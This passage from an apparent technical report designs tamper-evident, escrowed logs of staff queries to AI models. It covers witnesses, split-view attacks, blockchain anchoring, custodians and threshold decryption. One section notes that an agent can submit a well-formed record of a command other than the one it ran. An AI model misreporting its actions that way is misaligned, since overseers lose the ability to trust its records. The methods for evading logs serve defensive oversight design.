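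A full tile is 8 KB and never changes, so an operator can keep it in cheap storage and serve it without special software. Crosby and Wallach had noted that completed branches also never change and said they could be written directly to write-once storage. A developer could therefore put each full tile in a bucket locked in compliance mode. At the assumed volume, the recorder would fill about 781,000 bottom-level tiles a day. An inclusion proof for a year's log would require downloading up to five tiles, or 40 KB, which is much more than the 1,184 bytes of hashes in the proof but still small.

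Downloading tiles also reveals less about what the auditor is looking for. Laurie and colleagues warn that when a browser asks a log for an inclusion proof, the log's operator learns which website the user has visited. Similarly, an auditor who asked an AI developer for an inclusion proof for one query would reveal which query she suspected. If she downloaded a tile instead, the developer would learn only that she was interested in one of its 256 entries, and she could hide even that by downloading all the tiles for the day.

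The IETF has extended transparency logs to signed statements in general, in a system called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). An issuer, such as a software company, signs a statement about a product. A transparency service checks that the statement meets its rules, adds it to a log and returns a receipt that anyone can use to check that the statement is in the log. In June 2026 the IETF published Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues' *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, which defines the system for statements with a single issuer.

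Some companion documents were still unfinished in the autumn. IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page showed in the summer that the specification of how programs communicate with such a service was awaiting publication and one receipt format was still being approved. In late September the working group was considering whether to adopt another format. SCITT is therefore usable as a design, but a developer that built on it now might have to change its software later. It would suit approvals and risk waivers, which are few and have a clear signer, better than a stream of 2,315 secret queries a second.

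### Secret queries have no domain owners

Certificate logs work well because the entries are public and the people a false entry would harm can recognise it. A bank, for example, knows which certificates it ordered, so it can spot a false one without help from the log's operator. Logs of staff queries have no readers who can check the entries independently in this way.

| | Website certificates | Staff queries |
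|---|---|---|
| Who can read the entries | Anyone | A few people with permission |
| Who can recognise a bad entry | The domain's owner | A reviewer with access and enough expertise |
| Who refuses to proceed without a log entry | The user's browser | The developer's own gateway |
| Who holds a receipt if an entry disappears | The website, and every browser that visited it | The person who sent the query, unless the gateway sends a copy elsewhere |

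An outsider with only the hashes can check that new entries are added without changing old ones, and that an entry she receives later is the original. She cannot tell whether an entry describes a harmless test or an attempt to corrupt a model, or whether the recorder missed a query. Google's description of these data structures distinguishes checks that any user can make from full audits, which require the whole dataset and which Google expects a few dedicated auditors to carry out. Looking for misconduct in staff queries always requires a full audit, which only people given access by the developer can do.

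In the opening example, suppose an outside auditor had kept the tree head from the day after the engineer's last query. Once the engineer had deleted his forty entries, the developer could no longer produce a valid consistency proof. The auditor would know that someone had changed the log, but she could not tell where from the tree head alone. If she had also kept the bottom-level hashes, about 2.3 TB for a year, she could see which forty entries were missing. To read them, she would still need a surviving copy of the text, which would probably be encrypted because the queries are secret.

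If the engineer had left the entries in place, the tree would have worked correctly and revealed nothing. A domain owner has good reason to report a false certificate, but the person who best understands a suspicious query is usually the one who sent it, and he has good reason to stay silent. He would not report a missing entry either, even if he held a receipt for it. The gateway should therefore send receipts to someone else and release the answer only once the entry is in a signed tree, not when the recorder has merely promised to add it.

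Some employees could partly fill the domain owner's role. Each could regularly receive a list of the queries logged under their own name, which would show if a colleague had used their credentials. The team responsible for a model without guardrails could receive every query to it and compare them with the permissions it had granted. Both groups know which queries to expect, but they work for the developer, so an executive could order them to ignore what they found.

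### Right to History's log of agent actions

Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, applies the structure of certificate logs to AI agents. The paper argues that people are entitled to a complete and verifiable record of what agents do on their own computers. Zhang's program PunkGo, which works as a gatekeeper for the record, implements this:

1. An agent submits an action, such as reading a file, changing one or reporting the result of a command.
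2. PunkGo checks whether the agent may take that kind of action on that target.
3. It charges the action against the agent's budget, which stops one agent from flooding the system.
4. It adds the action to a Merkle tree and returns a receipt with the entry's position and hash.

The owner can also require approval for certain actions. PunkGo then logs the request, waits for a person to decide, and logs the decision. A rejected request still costs the agent 20% of the action's price, so it cannot test the limits for free. An AI developer could use such a rule for queries to models without guardrails, with the request and the approval next to each other in the log.

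In one test, Zhang logged five actions and then changed the third directly in the database. The entry no longer matched its hash, and its inclusion proof failed against the original root. PunkGo took a median of 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds per action and handled about 400 actions a second, which is enough for one person's agents but about a sixth of the assumed rate. An inclusion proof in a log of 10,000 entries was 448 bytes, which matches the formula. Producing it took 19 milliseconds because the software first loads every hash in the tree, which also made a test with 100,000 entries impractical. Loading only the necessary parts of the tree, as tile-based logs do, would remove that limit.

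PunkGo does not log actions that it refuses. In another test, five of 20 actions were attempts to change protected parts of the system, and PunkGo blocked all five without logging them. Zhang argues that the budget discourages repeated attempts and says that owners could choose to log refusals. An AI developer should log them, because five failed attempts to reach a model without guardrails may be the first sign of misuse.

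PunkGo also records what an agent reports, which may differ from what the agent did. An agent can run one command and submit a well-formed record of another, because PunkGo checks the report's format but does not run the command itself. A developer would get better evidence from the tool runner, which executes the commands.

PunkGo is meant to protect a computer's owner from untrustworthy agents, so it trusts whoever has root access. That person can stop PunkGo, edit the database and build a new tree in which every proof is valid. This is the largest difference from an AI developer's situation, where the people with root access are among those the log is meant to hold to account. Zhang suggests running the program in protected hardware and regularly publishing the tree's root hash outside the machine. PunkGo can already export signed tree heads for this purpose, but it has no outside party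 to receive and compare them.

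## Copies and signatures held by independent parties

An auditor can check a log against the tree heads she has kept, but she can't tell from them whether anyone else received the same ones. A developer can create what engineers call a split view by keeping two logs, each with valid proofs, and showing them to different people.

An executive who wanted to hide the engineer's forty queries might need a second version of the log. Suppose an outside auditor, Ruth, has collected tree heads since before the first query but isn't allowed to read entries. Another auditor, Omar, arrives later with permission to read everything but has no earlier tree heads. If the developer removed the queries from the log Ruth follows, its next consistency proof would fail. The developer instead leaves that log alone, makes a copy without the queries, signs new tree heads for the copy and gives it to Omar. Every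 proof that either auditor requests is valid, even though the log Omar reads is missing the queries.

In the toy log of eight jobs, the true root is 90, and changing job 2 from 64 chips to 2 gives a root of 52. If Ruth and Omar each have a signed tree head for eight entries, hers with root 90 and his with root 52, they can compare them to prove that someone with the developer's key signed two different histories. But auditors may not know about each other, and their contracts may forbid them to share what they receive.

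### What a witness stores and checks

A witness makes this comparison routine. It is an independent party that signs a tree head only after checking that it is consistent with the last one it signed. Besides its own signing key, it needs only the developer's public key and the size and root of that last tree head, which take up about 40 bytes. Each round works as follows:

1. The developer sends a new signed tree head and a consistency proof that starts from the size the witness last signed.
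2. The witness checks the developer's signature.
3. If the new log is smaller than the old one, the witness refuses to sign. If the sizes are equal, it refuses unless the roots are identical.
4. If the new log is larger, the witness uses the proof to recompute both roots. It refuses unless they match the root it stored and the root in the new tree head.
5. The witness saves the new size and root to disk.
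6. It signs the tree head and returns the signature.

A witness that had signed the toy log at six entries, with root 92, would sign the honest eight-entry log but refuse the altered one because it has no valid consistency proof.

Step 5 has to come before step 6 because otherwise a crash could erase the witness's record of a tree head it had signed, and the witness might then sign a conflicting one. Restoring a witness from an old backup creates the same risk.

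Two signed tree heads with the same size but different roots prove that the log has conflicting versions, and anyone can check this. When a witness refuses to sign because a consistency proof between tree heads of different sizes failed, the cause may be a software fault rather than misconduct. The witness should therefore ask for the proof again and, if that fails too, keep both tree heads and raise an alarm.

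Witnessing requires little data. Even with a new tree head every second, the proofs for a year-old log would total about 105 MB a day. But a witness never reads the entries, so it will sign tree heads even if the entries are false. It also has to accept its first tree head on trust, which is a reason to appoint witnesses before anyone has a motive to alter the log.

### How many witnesses have to sign

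A single witness can go offline, have its key stolen or collude with the developer. A developer can instead appoint n witnesses, and auditors can require signatures from at least k of them before accepting a tree head.

If each tree head needs signatures from k of n witnesses, two conflicting tree heads need at least 2k signatures between them, so at least 2k − n witnesses must sign both. An honest witness never does that, so a split view requires at least 2k − n dishonest witnesses. The log can keep running with up to n − k witnesses offline.

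| Signatures required | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Witnesses that may be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | None | 3 |
| 3 of 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 of 7 | 3 | 2 |

Under the 3-of-5 rule, the developer could send one tree head to witnesses A and B, send a conflicting one to C and D, and have E sign both. Each tree head would then have three signatures. Someone who stole E's key could also sign both, even if E's operator were honest. Under the 4-of-5 rule, three witnesses would have to sign both tree heads.

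Under the stricter rule, however, two simultaneous failures stop the log from getting a valid tree head. If the gateway waits for one before it releases answers, the models stop too. Adding witnesses helps against both forgery and outages. To require d dishonest witnesses for a forgery and tolerate f offline ones, a developer needs d + 2f witnesses and d + f signatures. For example, d = 3 and f = 2 requires 5 signatures from 7 witnesses. For staff queries, 4 of 5 seems a reasonable start, because a short outage does less harm than a successful forgery.

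These numbers hold only if the witnesses fail independently. Five witnesses that rent servers from the same cloud provider or run the same faulty software may offer little more protection than one.

### How long recent entries stay open to change

Until witnesses sign a tree head that covers an entry, someone can rewrite that entry without contradicting any record held outside the developer. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), a design for recording the actions of AI agents, calls this period the compromise window. At the assumed volume, a daily tree head leaves up to 200 million entries exposed, an hourly one up to 8.3 million, and one every minute up to about 139,000.

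With daily tree heads, the engineer could have sent his queries each afternoon and deleted them the same evening. With a tree head every minute, he would have had to delete each query within a minute, which a script could do. A short interval is therefore not enough for the most dangerous models. For these, the gateway can hold back the answer until the witnesses have signed a tree head that covers both query and answer. If the recorder issues a tree head every second, the user waits perhaps a second or two longer.

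The developer can also widen the window by sending tree heads late. Bindschaedler and colleagues list such delay among the weaknesses of their own design and note that catching it requires an outside observer. A witness can fill this role if its contract sets a deadline and names the people it must tell when a tree head is overdue.

### Tree heads, encrypted entries or readable entries

Outsiders can detect a deletion with very little data, but they need a copy of the entries to undo it.

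| What the outsider holds | Volume after one year | What the outsider can do if someone deletes the forty queries | What a thief would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signed tree head a minute | 59 MB | Show that the log has changed | The number of entries each minute |
| Encrypted entries | 730 TB | Identify the missing entries and return them, still encrypted | Sizes and times, unless the thief also gets the key |
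| Readable entries | 730 TB | Identify, return and read them | Everything |

An executive might delete log entries even knowing that the deletion would be detected. The company could blame a failed disk, and outsiders would have reason to suspect it but no evidence of what the forty queries said. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that Agent Flight Recorder has the same limit. If the stored text is lost and nobody has another copy, the published hash shows only that a log existed.

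An encrypted copy fills this gap without letting its holder read staff queries. The developer should not be the only party able to decrypt it, and several parties can each hold part of the key. The tree should cover the encrypted entries, so that the custodian can rebuild the root from its own copy and compare it with the witnessed one. Otherwise the developer could send 730 TB of random bytes and the custodian would not know. In Agent Flight Recorder, the hashes cover the original text, so a custodian without the key could not make this check.

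Some organisations do send readable records to an outsider. In the talk *High Integrity Research Practices at Palisade*, Volkov (2025) says that Palisade, which builds demonstrations of AI risks for policymakers, records all its model calls with an independent provider so that its researchers can't change them afterwards. When a critic on Twitter accused the group, in a widely shared thread, of making extraordinary claims, its researchers showed him their data and he withdrew the accusation. The practice suits researchers who want others to believe their results, though the protection depends on what the provider lets a customer delete. Sending an outsider readable records of queries as dangerous as the engineer's forty queries would be reckless.

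A developer could combine these options by giving tree heads to all its witnesses and encrypted entries to two custodians in different countries. Each custodian would need to be able to receive about 23 MB a second and have a storage budget like those already estimated for locked buckets. Readable entries could stay on the developer's premises, where reviewers would see only the ones they needed.

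### Anchoring in a public blockchain

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together under shared rules, so that no single operator can rewrite it. Anchoring a log means placing its root hash in such a ledger, where anyone can read it. Agent Flight Recorder does this in four steps:

1. The recorder turns each agent action into an entry that contains the hash of the entry before it.
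2. It groups a fixed number of entries, such as 100, into an epoch and builds a Merkle tree over them.
3. It joins the tree's root to the previous epoch's hash and hashes the result: R(t) = H(M(t) || R(t−1)), where M(t) is the tree's root for epoch t.
4. It sends R(t), which is 32 bytes long, and a pointer to the previous epoch to a small program on the blockchain. The program stores them with the epoch number, the sender's address and the time.

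No text from the log reaches the blockchain. If the same sender later submits a different hash for an epoch, the earlier one counts, and the later one is evidence of misconduct.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design on a log of 10,000 artificial events by editing, deleting and reordering entries at ten positions. The hash chain alone missed changes to the final entry because no later hash covered it, but the chain and Merkle trees together caught them. The researchers also created a second version of the log that split off from the original. Neither the chain nor the trees revealed the split, since both versions were valid, but comparing the second version with the anchored hashes exposed it at all ten positions. These results follow almost directly from how hashes work. They show that the software works as designed, but provide little evidence about how people would attack a real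 deployment.

The researchers measured how much computation each anchor used in 100 transactions on a test network. From this, they estimated that anchoring 100,000 entries, with one anchor per 100 entries, would cost $6,885 on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and $2.30 on a cheaper network that settles its transactions on Ethereum in batches. These estimates assume particular fee levels and a price of $2,500 for Ethereum's currency, both of which fluctuate.

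At $2.30 per 100,000 entries, the assumed log would cost about $1.7 million a year on the cheaper network. But the fee depends on the number of anchors, not the number of entries each one covers, so a developer can save money by anchoring at fixed times.

| Time between anchors | Anchors a year | Yearly cost on the cheaper network | Yearly cost on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 525,600 | $1,200 | $3.6 million |
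| 1 hour | 8,760 | $20 | $60,000 |
| 1 day | 365 | $0.84 | $2,500 |

The cheaper networks often rely on a single operator to put transactions in order. If that operator's machines fail, new anchors may be delayed, but existing ones remain valid.

A developer could still create a split view by anchoring two logs from different addresses and telling each auditor that hers is the official one. Agent Flight Recorder therefore has the operator publish its address separately, for example in a signed statement, and auditors have to check that they all received the same statement. Unlike a witness, the blockchain program stores any hash it receives without first checking a consistency proof, so someone else has to verify that each epoch follows from the last.

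Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a blockchain mainly for disputes between parties who never agreed on a neutral intermediary. They think a transparency log or a timestamping service may be simpler and cheaper when the parties know their auditors in advance, though they did not test their system against either. An AI developer can name its auditors in advance, so witnesses should be its main protection, with an hourly anchor as an inexpensive backup in case several witnesses collude.

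### Apple's software log and WhatsApp's key directory

Outsiders already check logs for two services with very many users. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. In the design Apple's security engineers published in 2024, Apple lists every production release of the server software in a public append-only log and publishes the software for researchers to inspect. A phone encrypts its request so that a server can read it only after proving that it runs a listed release. Apple could still publish a harmful release, but it could not secretly use an unlisted one as long as the phones enforce this rule. Apple also writes the phones' software, so users depend on researchers who examine that software too.

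Apple's log covers software releases, not what users or staff ask. But if a developer's storage system releases guardrail-free weights only to servers that record queries, the developer could use Apple's method to require proof that those servers run a publicly listed version of the recording software.

Messaging-key directories are closer to a log of staff queries, because their contents are private. WhatsApp keeps a directory of the public keys that phones use to encrypt messages. Anyone who could secretly replace a person's key might be able to read messages meant for them. WhatsApp commits the directory to a tree of hashes. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, announced in 2024 that it had begun to audit the updates. It checks a proof that each new version preserves the one before, then signs the result, without learning whose keys the directory contains.

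A witness for a log of staff queries would do much the same work as the auditor of WhatsApp's key directory. But WhatsApp users' phones can also check the directory for false keys, as domain owners check certificate logs, and staff query logs have no outside readers who could do this. Relying on a single auditor also means that only one signature is required, so one stolen signing key would be enough to show different versions of the log to different readers, known as a split view.

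### Candidates for custodian

The best party to hold tree heads may be a poor choice to hold the log entries. Independence matters most for a witness, because someone who stole its tree heads would learn little. A party that holds the entries needs security at least as good as the developer's.

| Candidate | Independence from the developer | Security | Likely pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Weak, since the developer is a major customer | Strong | Loss of a large contract |
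| Audit firm | Moderate, since the developer pays its fees | Usually good | Loss of a client |
| Safety nonprofit | Moderate to strong | Limited by its size | Loss of access to models and staff |
| Government body | Strong | Varies widely | Orders from political leaders |
| Rival developer | Strong | Strong | Temptation to spy or obstruct |

Cloud providers have the storage and the experience, but Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns one in OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. By that standard, none of the three could be a custodian for the developer it has invested in. A provider could still store encrypted entries for a custodian if the custodian rented the space in its own name.

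Audit firms have long experience keeping clients' secrets and a reputation to protect. Their weakness is that the client chooses and pays them. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that experts have raised a similar concern about evaluators of AI models, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who carries out the reviews. A developer would find it harder to replace a custodian quietly if a regulator appointed the custodian, or if the developer had to give public notice and wait several months before ending the contract.

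METR, the nonprofit that investigated the July agent incident, shows the appeal and the difficulty of using a safety nonprofit as a witness. It accepts no payment for risk assessments, but developers give it access to models and free use of them. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledges that it set a relatively high bar for contesting companies' redactions because it needed good working relationships with them. It would face less pressure as a witness, because a consistency proof either passes or fails and METR would have little room to soften the result.

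Security would be the harder test for METR. It uses codenames for unreleased models and keeps separate, restricted copies of its code for each evaluation (METR, 2026). According to its list of updates, attackers stole a key for using public models in 2026 and later that year systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. These incidents would matter little if METR held only tree heads, but they are a reason for caution about giving a small organisation 730 TB of entries that foreign intelligence services might want.

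A government body can demand records by law, and the developer can't dismiss it. But an official who wanted to use a developer's models for an illegitimate purpose could pressure both the company and the government custodian. A rival developer has the strongest motive to report a fault, but might also refuse to sign in order to halt a competitor's work. Under a 4-of-5 rule, one such refusal would have no effect. A rival could also use the tree heads to work out how many entries the developer creates each minute, and so roughly how busy its agents are, unless the recorder adds dummy entries to hide the count.

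No candidate does well in every column, so the witnesses should be of different kinds. With one witness of each kind and a 4-of-5 rule, a developer would have to persuade three organisations that answer to different people to cooperate.

### METR's access at Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026, a month after committing to stronger outside assessment, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's risk teams, NDTV reports. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, but it may not reveal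 the redacted material.

These terms govern what METR may see and publish, but they do not by themselves make METR a custodian of the records. Someone who reads records on a company's own systems may not notice that an administrator deleted some of them the week before. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. But bank examiners can check a bank's books against records held by customers and other banks, while no outside party holds matching records of staff queries. A signed tree head, sent to METR every minute and stored on METR's own machines, would provide an outside record to check the log against. It would reveal nothing about customers, legal advice or model architecture.

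Being allowed to publish findings matters as much to independent parties as being allowed to inspect. According to a later METR report on Anthropic, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, redactions removed some of the findings that had most influenced the report's conclusions about risk. Redaction went further in a pilot at OpenAI that ran from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The two groups agreed to publish only a broad summary, gave OpenAI the right to redact it, and could not independently disclose the redactions. METR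 has said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings it could share, Mint reports.

METR's statement concerns the redaction of a report and is not evidence that anyone at OpenAI altered a log. But the pilot's terms would be unsuitable for a custodian, which might find a failed consistency proof and have no right to tell anyone. A custody contract should let the custodian publish such a failure immediately and without approval. The notice would need only the two signed tree heads and an account of the failed check, so it would contain little confidential material.

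OpenAI's newer agreements, signed in November with METR and three other organisations, partly protect evaluators' freedom to publish what they find. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but may not ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Two conflicting tree heads with valid signatures would meet the second condition, since anyone can check them without OpenAI's help.

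Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Staff may also be wary of such conversations. OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers whom it suspected of leaking information about model designs to an outside safety researcher. Mint reports that the company told the Wall Street Journal that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising concerns. The researchers dispute that account, and one says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. Witnessing depends less on such conversations, because the recorder sends tree heads automatically and a witness can notice a missing one without an employee reporting it.

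## Encrypted logs with keys held in escrow

A custodian can store encrypted entries without being able to read them, but someone has to decrypt them if an investigation begins. If only the developer has the key, an executive can destroy it or refuse to use it, while a single outsider with the key can read everything. In escrow, independent parties hold the key, or parts of it, and use it only under agreed conditions.

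Staff queries need this much care because they can contain sensitive information. Researchers paste in unreleased methods, and security staff describe unfixed flaws. Lawyers ask about pending cases, and the company could lose its legal privilege if their queries were shown to outsiders. Employees also ask about their health, their pay and their colleagues. Waters, Balfanz and colleagues point out in *Building an Encrypted and Searchable Audit Log*, a 2004 paper on logging database queries, that if the log also stores the results, anyone who can read it can in effect read the database without passing its access controls. AI agents increase this risk because their log entries contain whatever files and messages they opened.

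### A fresh key for every entry

Waters and colleagues encrypt each record under its own random key. In a log of staff queries, the recorder would do the following for entry number i:

1. It generates a random 256-bit key, K(i).
2. It encrypts the query and answer, m(i), under that key: C(i) = E(K(i), m(i)).
3. It encrypts the key itself to the escrow public key: W(i) = Encrypt(escrow public key, K(i)). Engineers call W(i) a wrapped key.
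4. It adds C(i) and W(i) to the log, and the Merkle tree covers both.
5. It erases K(i) and its own copy of the text.

Because the tree covers the encrypted entry, witnesses and custodians can do their checks without reading a word.

Using a fresh key for each entry also limits what each disclosure reveals. To open one of the engineer's forty queries, the key holders decrypt one 32-byte key, and whoever receives it can read only that entry. If the whole log used one key, releasing it to open a single entry would expose all 73 billion in a year's log. Each wrapped key takes about 80 bytes with common methods, which adds 16 GB a day to the assumed log, or less than 1%.

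An intruder who takes over the recorder cannot read earlier entries, because the recorder has only the public key, but can read new ones before the recorder encrypts them.

For routine entries, the recorder can wrap a second copy of K(i) under a key that the developer's own review team holds. The team can then do its daily work without the custodians, who would step in if someone ordered the team to ignore entries. Entries from guardrail-free models could have only the escrow copy of K(i).

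### Hashes that outsiders can guess

A developer may want to prove one fact about an entry, such as who sent it, without having the custodians open the rest. It could store a separate hash of each field, as in Kao's fixed-size entries, and later reveal only the relevant field. But Kao's warning about guessable fields applies here. If the company has 5,000 employees, someone could identify the sender by hashing all 5,000 names and comparing the results with the stored hash. A short prompt is harder to guess, but a computer that tries a billion candidates a second can get through a trillion in 17 minutes.

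The remedy is to add a salt, a random value r, before hashing:

c = H(m || r)

The result is a commitment, a value that fixes the data without revealing it. It hides m because an outsider who guesses the right text would also have to guess r, and a 256-bit salt has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. It is also binding because the developer cannot find a different text and salt that give the same c. To open the commitment, the developer reveals m and r, and anyone can recompute the hash. Frankle, Park and colleagues build their commitments this way in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (2018), using SHA-256 and a 256-bit random string. For extremely sensitive data, they mention the Pedersen commitment, which hides its content even from someone with unlimited computing power.

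Every commitment needs its own salt. If the recorder reused a salt, identical prompts would have identical commitments, and opening one commitment would reveal the salt and let outsiders test guesses about all the others that used it. The recorder can put the salt inside the encrypted entry, so anyone who lawfully opens the entry can also check the commitment.

### Three of five custodians

Cutting the escrow private key into five pieces would be a poor way to share it, because each piece would reveal part of the key and losing one would make the key unusable. Secret sharing avoids both problems. Adi Shamir's method, which dates from 1979, hides the secret in a curve. If any three of five custodians should be able to recover it, the curve is a parabola,

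f(x) = s + ax + bx²

where s is the secret, and a and b are random. Suppose that s = 7, a = 3 and b = 2. The five custodians receive f(1) = 12, f(2) = 21, f(3) = 34, f(4) = 51 and f(5) = 72. Three points determine a parabola, so any three custodians can find s. The first three would calculate

3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7.

Two custodians together learn nothing about the secret, because for every possible secret there is a parabola that encodes it and passes through their two points. To make this exactly true, real systems use remainders after division by a very large prime instead of ordinary numbers.

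If the custodians rebuilt the private key each time they opened an entry, whoever assembled it could go on to open all the others. Threshold decryption avoids this. In one common method, each wrapped key contains a number U, and unwrapping it requires Uˢ. Each custodian raises U to the power of its own share and sends the result to the investigator, who combines them:

(U¹²)³ × (U²¹)⁻³ × U³⁴ = U³⁶⁻⁶³⁺³⁴ = U⁷

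She now has what she needs for that entry but has not learned s. The custodians should also generate their shares jointly, because if the developer chose s and handed out the shares, it could keep a copy of s, just as it could keep the first key in Schneier and Kelsey's method.

The threshold balances secrecy against availability. Suppose each of five custodians has a 5% chance of being corrupt and a 5% chance of being unavailable when needed, and all these failures are independent.

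| Custodians needed to open an entry | Chance that enough are corrupt to open entries secretly | Chance that too few are available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

The 0.12% figure for three of five is the sum of the chances that exactly three, four or five custodians are corrupt: 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ = 0.00116. The chance that three or more are unavailable is the same.

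Custodians, like witnesses, may not be independent, since they may share software, a cloud provider or a government that can give them orders. A 1% chance of an event that corrupts all five at once would raise the risk that at least three are corrupted from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Choosing custodians of different kinds in different countries reduces this risk, and probably helps more than adding a sixth or seventh of the same kind.

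### A lost key at the cryptographers' association

Key holders can also lose keys by accident. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) describes an online election held by the International Association for Cryptologic Research, whose members are experts in cryptography. Three trustees each held part of the decryption key, and the system required all three parts so that no two trustees could collude to read individual votes. One trustee irretrievably lost his part, and nobody could recover the result. The association decided to rerun the election with a scheme that requires only two of the three parts, which guards against another loss but makes it possible for two trustees to collude.

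If the key is lost, a developer cannot repeat a year of staff queries the way an association can repeat an election. Custodians should therefore practise using their shares, for example by decrypting a test entry every three months. They should treat a missing share as an emergency while the other four still work, because any three of the remaining custodians can then create a share for a replacement.

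### Ciphertext that contains nothing

A dishonest developer could write random bytes where an encrypted entry should be. The witnesses would not notice, because hashing works the same way on random bytes as on real ciphertext. The custodians would find out only when they tried to open the entry, perhaps years later, and the developer could blame a software fault. Wrapping the wrong key would have the same effect and would look even more like an accident.

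One answer is to require proof that each entry is properly encrypted. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Frankle and colleagues built one showing that whoever posted a commitment knows the text and salt behind it, and could therefore open it. The proof is 287 bytes long and takes a few milliseconds to check. A proof for escrow would also have to show that the wrapped key opens the ciphertext and that the ciphertext contains the committed text.

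Creating such proofs takes a lot of computing power. In tests on a 16-core computer, each proof took from a few seconds to a couple of minutes, depending on the type of proof and the length of the message, which was at most 1,232 bytes. At three seconds each, proofs for all 2,315 entries a second would require about 7,000 such computers, and more once the larger entries and more complicated claim are taken into account. Newer software may be faster, but for now a developer would probably reserve proofs for the most dangerous models.

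The easier solution is to test entries at random. After the witnesses have signed a tree head, the custodians pick entries that the developer could not have predicted and try to open them. If 1% of the log is meaningless, opening 300 random entries gives a 95% chance of finding at least one bad entry. Small targeted gaps are much harder to find. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of forty bad entries, the custodians would have to open about 7% of the group that contains them. That is 14 million entries if they test a whole day's log, but about 720 if they test a group of 10,000 queries to guardrail-free models. The custodians should therefore concentrate their testing on such groups.

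Each test exposes an employee's text to a stranger, so the tester should check only that the entry decrypts to intelligible text, and should keep no copy. A program could run this check without showing the text to anyone. Neither tests nor proofs can catch a recorder that encrypts a plausible but false query. Detecting that would require a second report, such as one from the inference server.

### Searching without opening everything

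If an investigator suspects the engineer, she won't know which of the billions of entries are his. If custodians decrypted the whole log so that she could search it, she would see everyone else's queries too, and the custodians would have to process huge amounts of data on machines that should stay offline as much as possible. Waters and colleagues designed their log to avoid both problems.

Their method uses identity-based encryption, in which any text can serve as a public key. Only the holder of a master secret, whom they call the audit escrow agent, can compute the matching private key.

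1. The recorder picks keywords for an entry, such as "user: Alice Smith". The label distinguishes queries sent by Alice Smith from queries that mention her.
2. For each keyword, it uses the keyword as a public key to encrypt a fixed marker together with K(i), and stores the result as a tag.
3. An investigator asks the escrow agent for the private key to one keyword.
4. If the agent agrees, she tries that private key on the tags of every entry. Where the marker appears, the entry matches, and she also has K(i) to decrypt it. Every other tag looks like random data.

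The tags do not reveal which keywords they contain, and having the private keys for many keywords does not help anyone compute the key for another keyword. A simpler version, in which each server holds a secret for making tags, failed because an intruder who stole that secret could search and decrypt everything the server had written with it.

In this design a single escrow agent holds the master secret s, which would give one party too much power over a log of staff queries. Five custodians can instead share s as before. The private key for keyword w is s × H₁(w), where H₁ maps the keyword to a point on a curve. Each custodian can therefore multiply H₁(w) by their own share, and any three can combine their results into the private key for that keyword without rebuilding s.

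The tests used a 2.8 GHz Pentium 4. Creating a tag took 180 milliseconds for a new keyword and 5 milliseconds for one used before. With five familiar keywords per entry, the assumed log would need 58 such processors to keep up. Searching took 81 milliseconds per entry, so one processor would need about 188 days to search one day of the log. Modern processors are faster, but grouping entries would help more. If the recorder wrote one index for each second of entries, a search would need only one slow calculation per index, and searching a day of the log would take about two hours. Waters and colleagues described this option without building it, and warned that the length of an index entry could reveal how often a keyword occurred.

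Keywords work better for database commands, which have a fixed vocabulary, than for conversations with a model, where the engineer could avoid revealing words such as "loyalty" and "filter". He has less control over the keywords that the gateway supplies, such as his name, the model and the date. But a private key for "user: Alice Smith" opens every query she has sent, including those about her health. *Time-scoped searching of encrypted audit logs* (Davis, Monrose and Reiter, 2004) describes a scheme that limits each search to authorised keywords in specific periods and guarantees the investigator complete results. A recorder could get part of this effect by combining facts such as the sender, the type of model and the month into one keyword.

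Waters and colleagues also describe a variant that separates finding entries from reading them. The tags contain only the marker, and the recorder encrypts K(i) under another public key belonging to the escrow agent. An investigator would first learn how many entries match, say forty, and then ask the custodians to open them. The custodians could refuse if the request covered too many entries, such as 9,000.

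### Openings that leave a public trace

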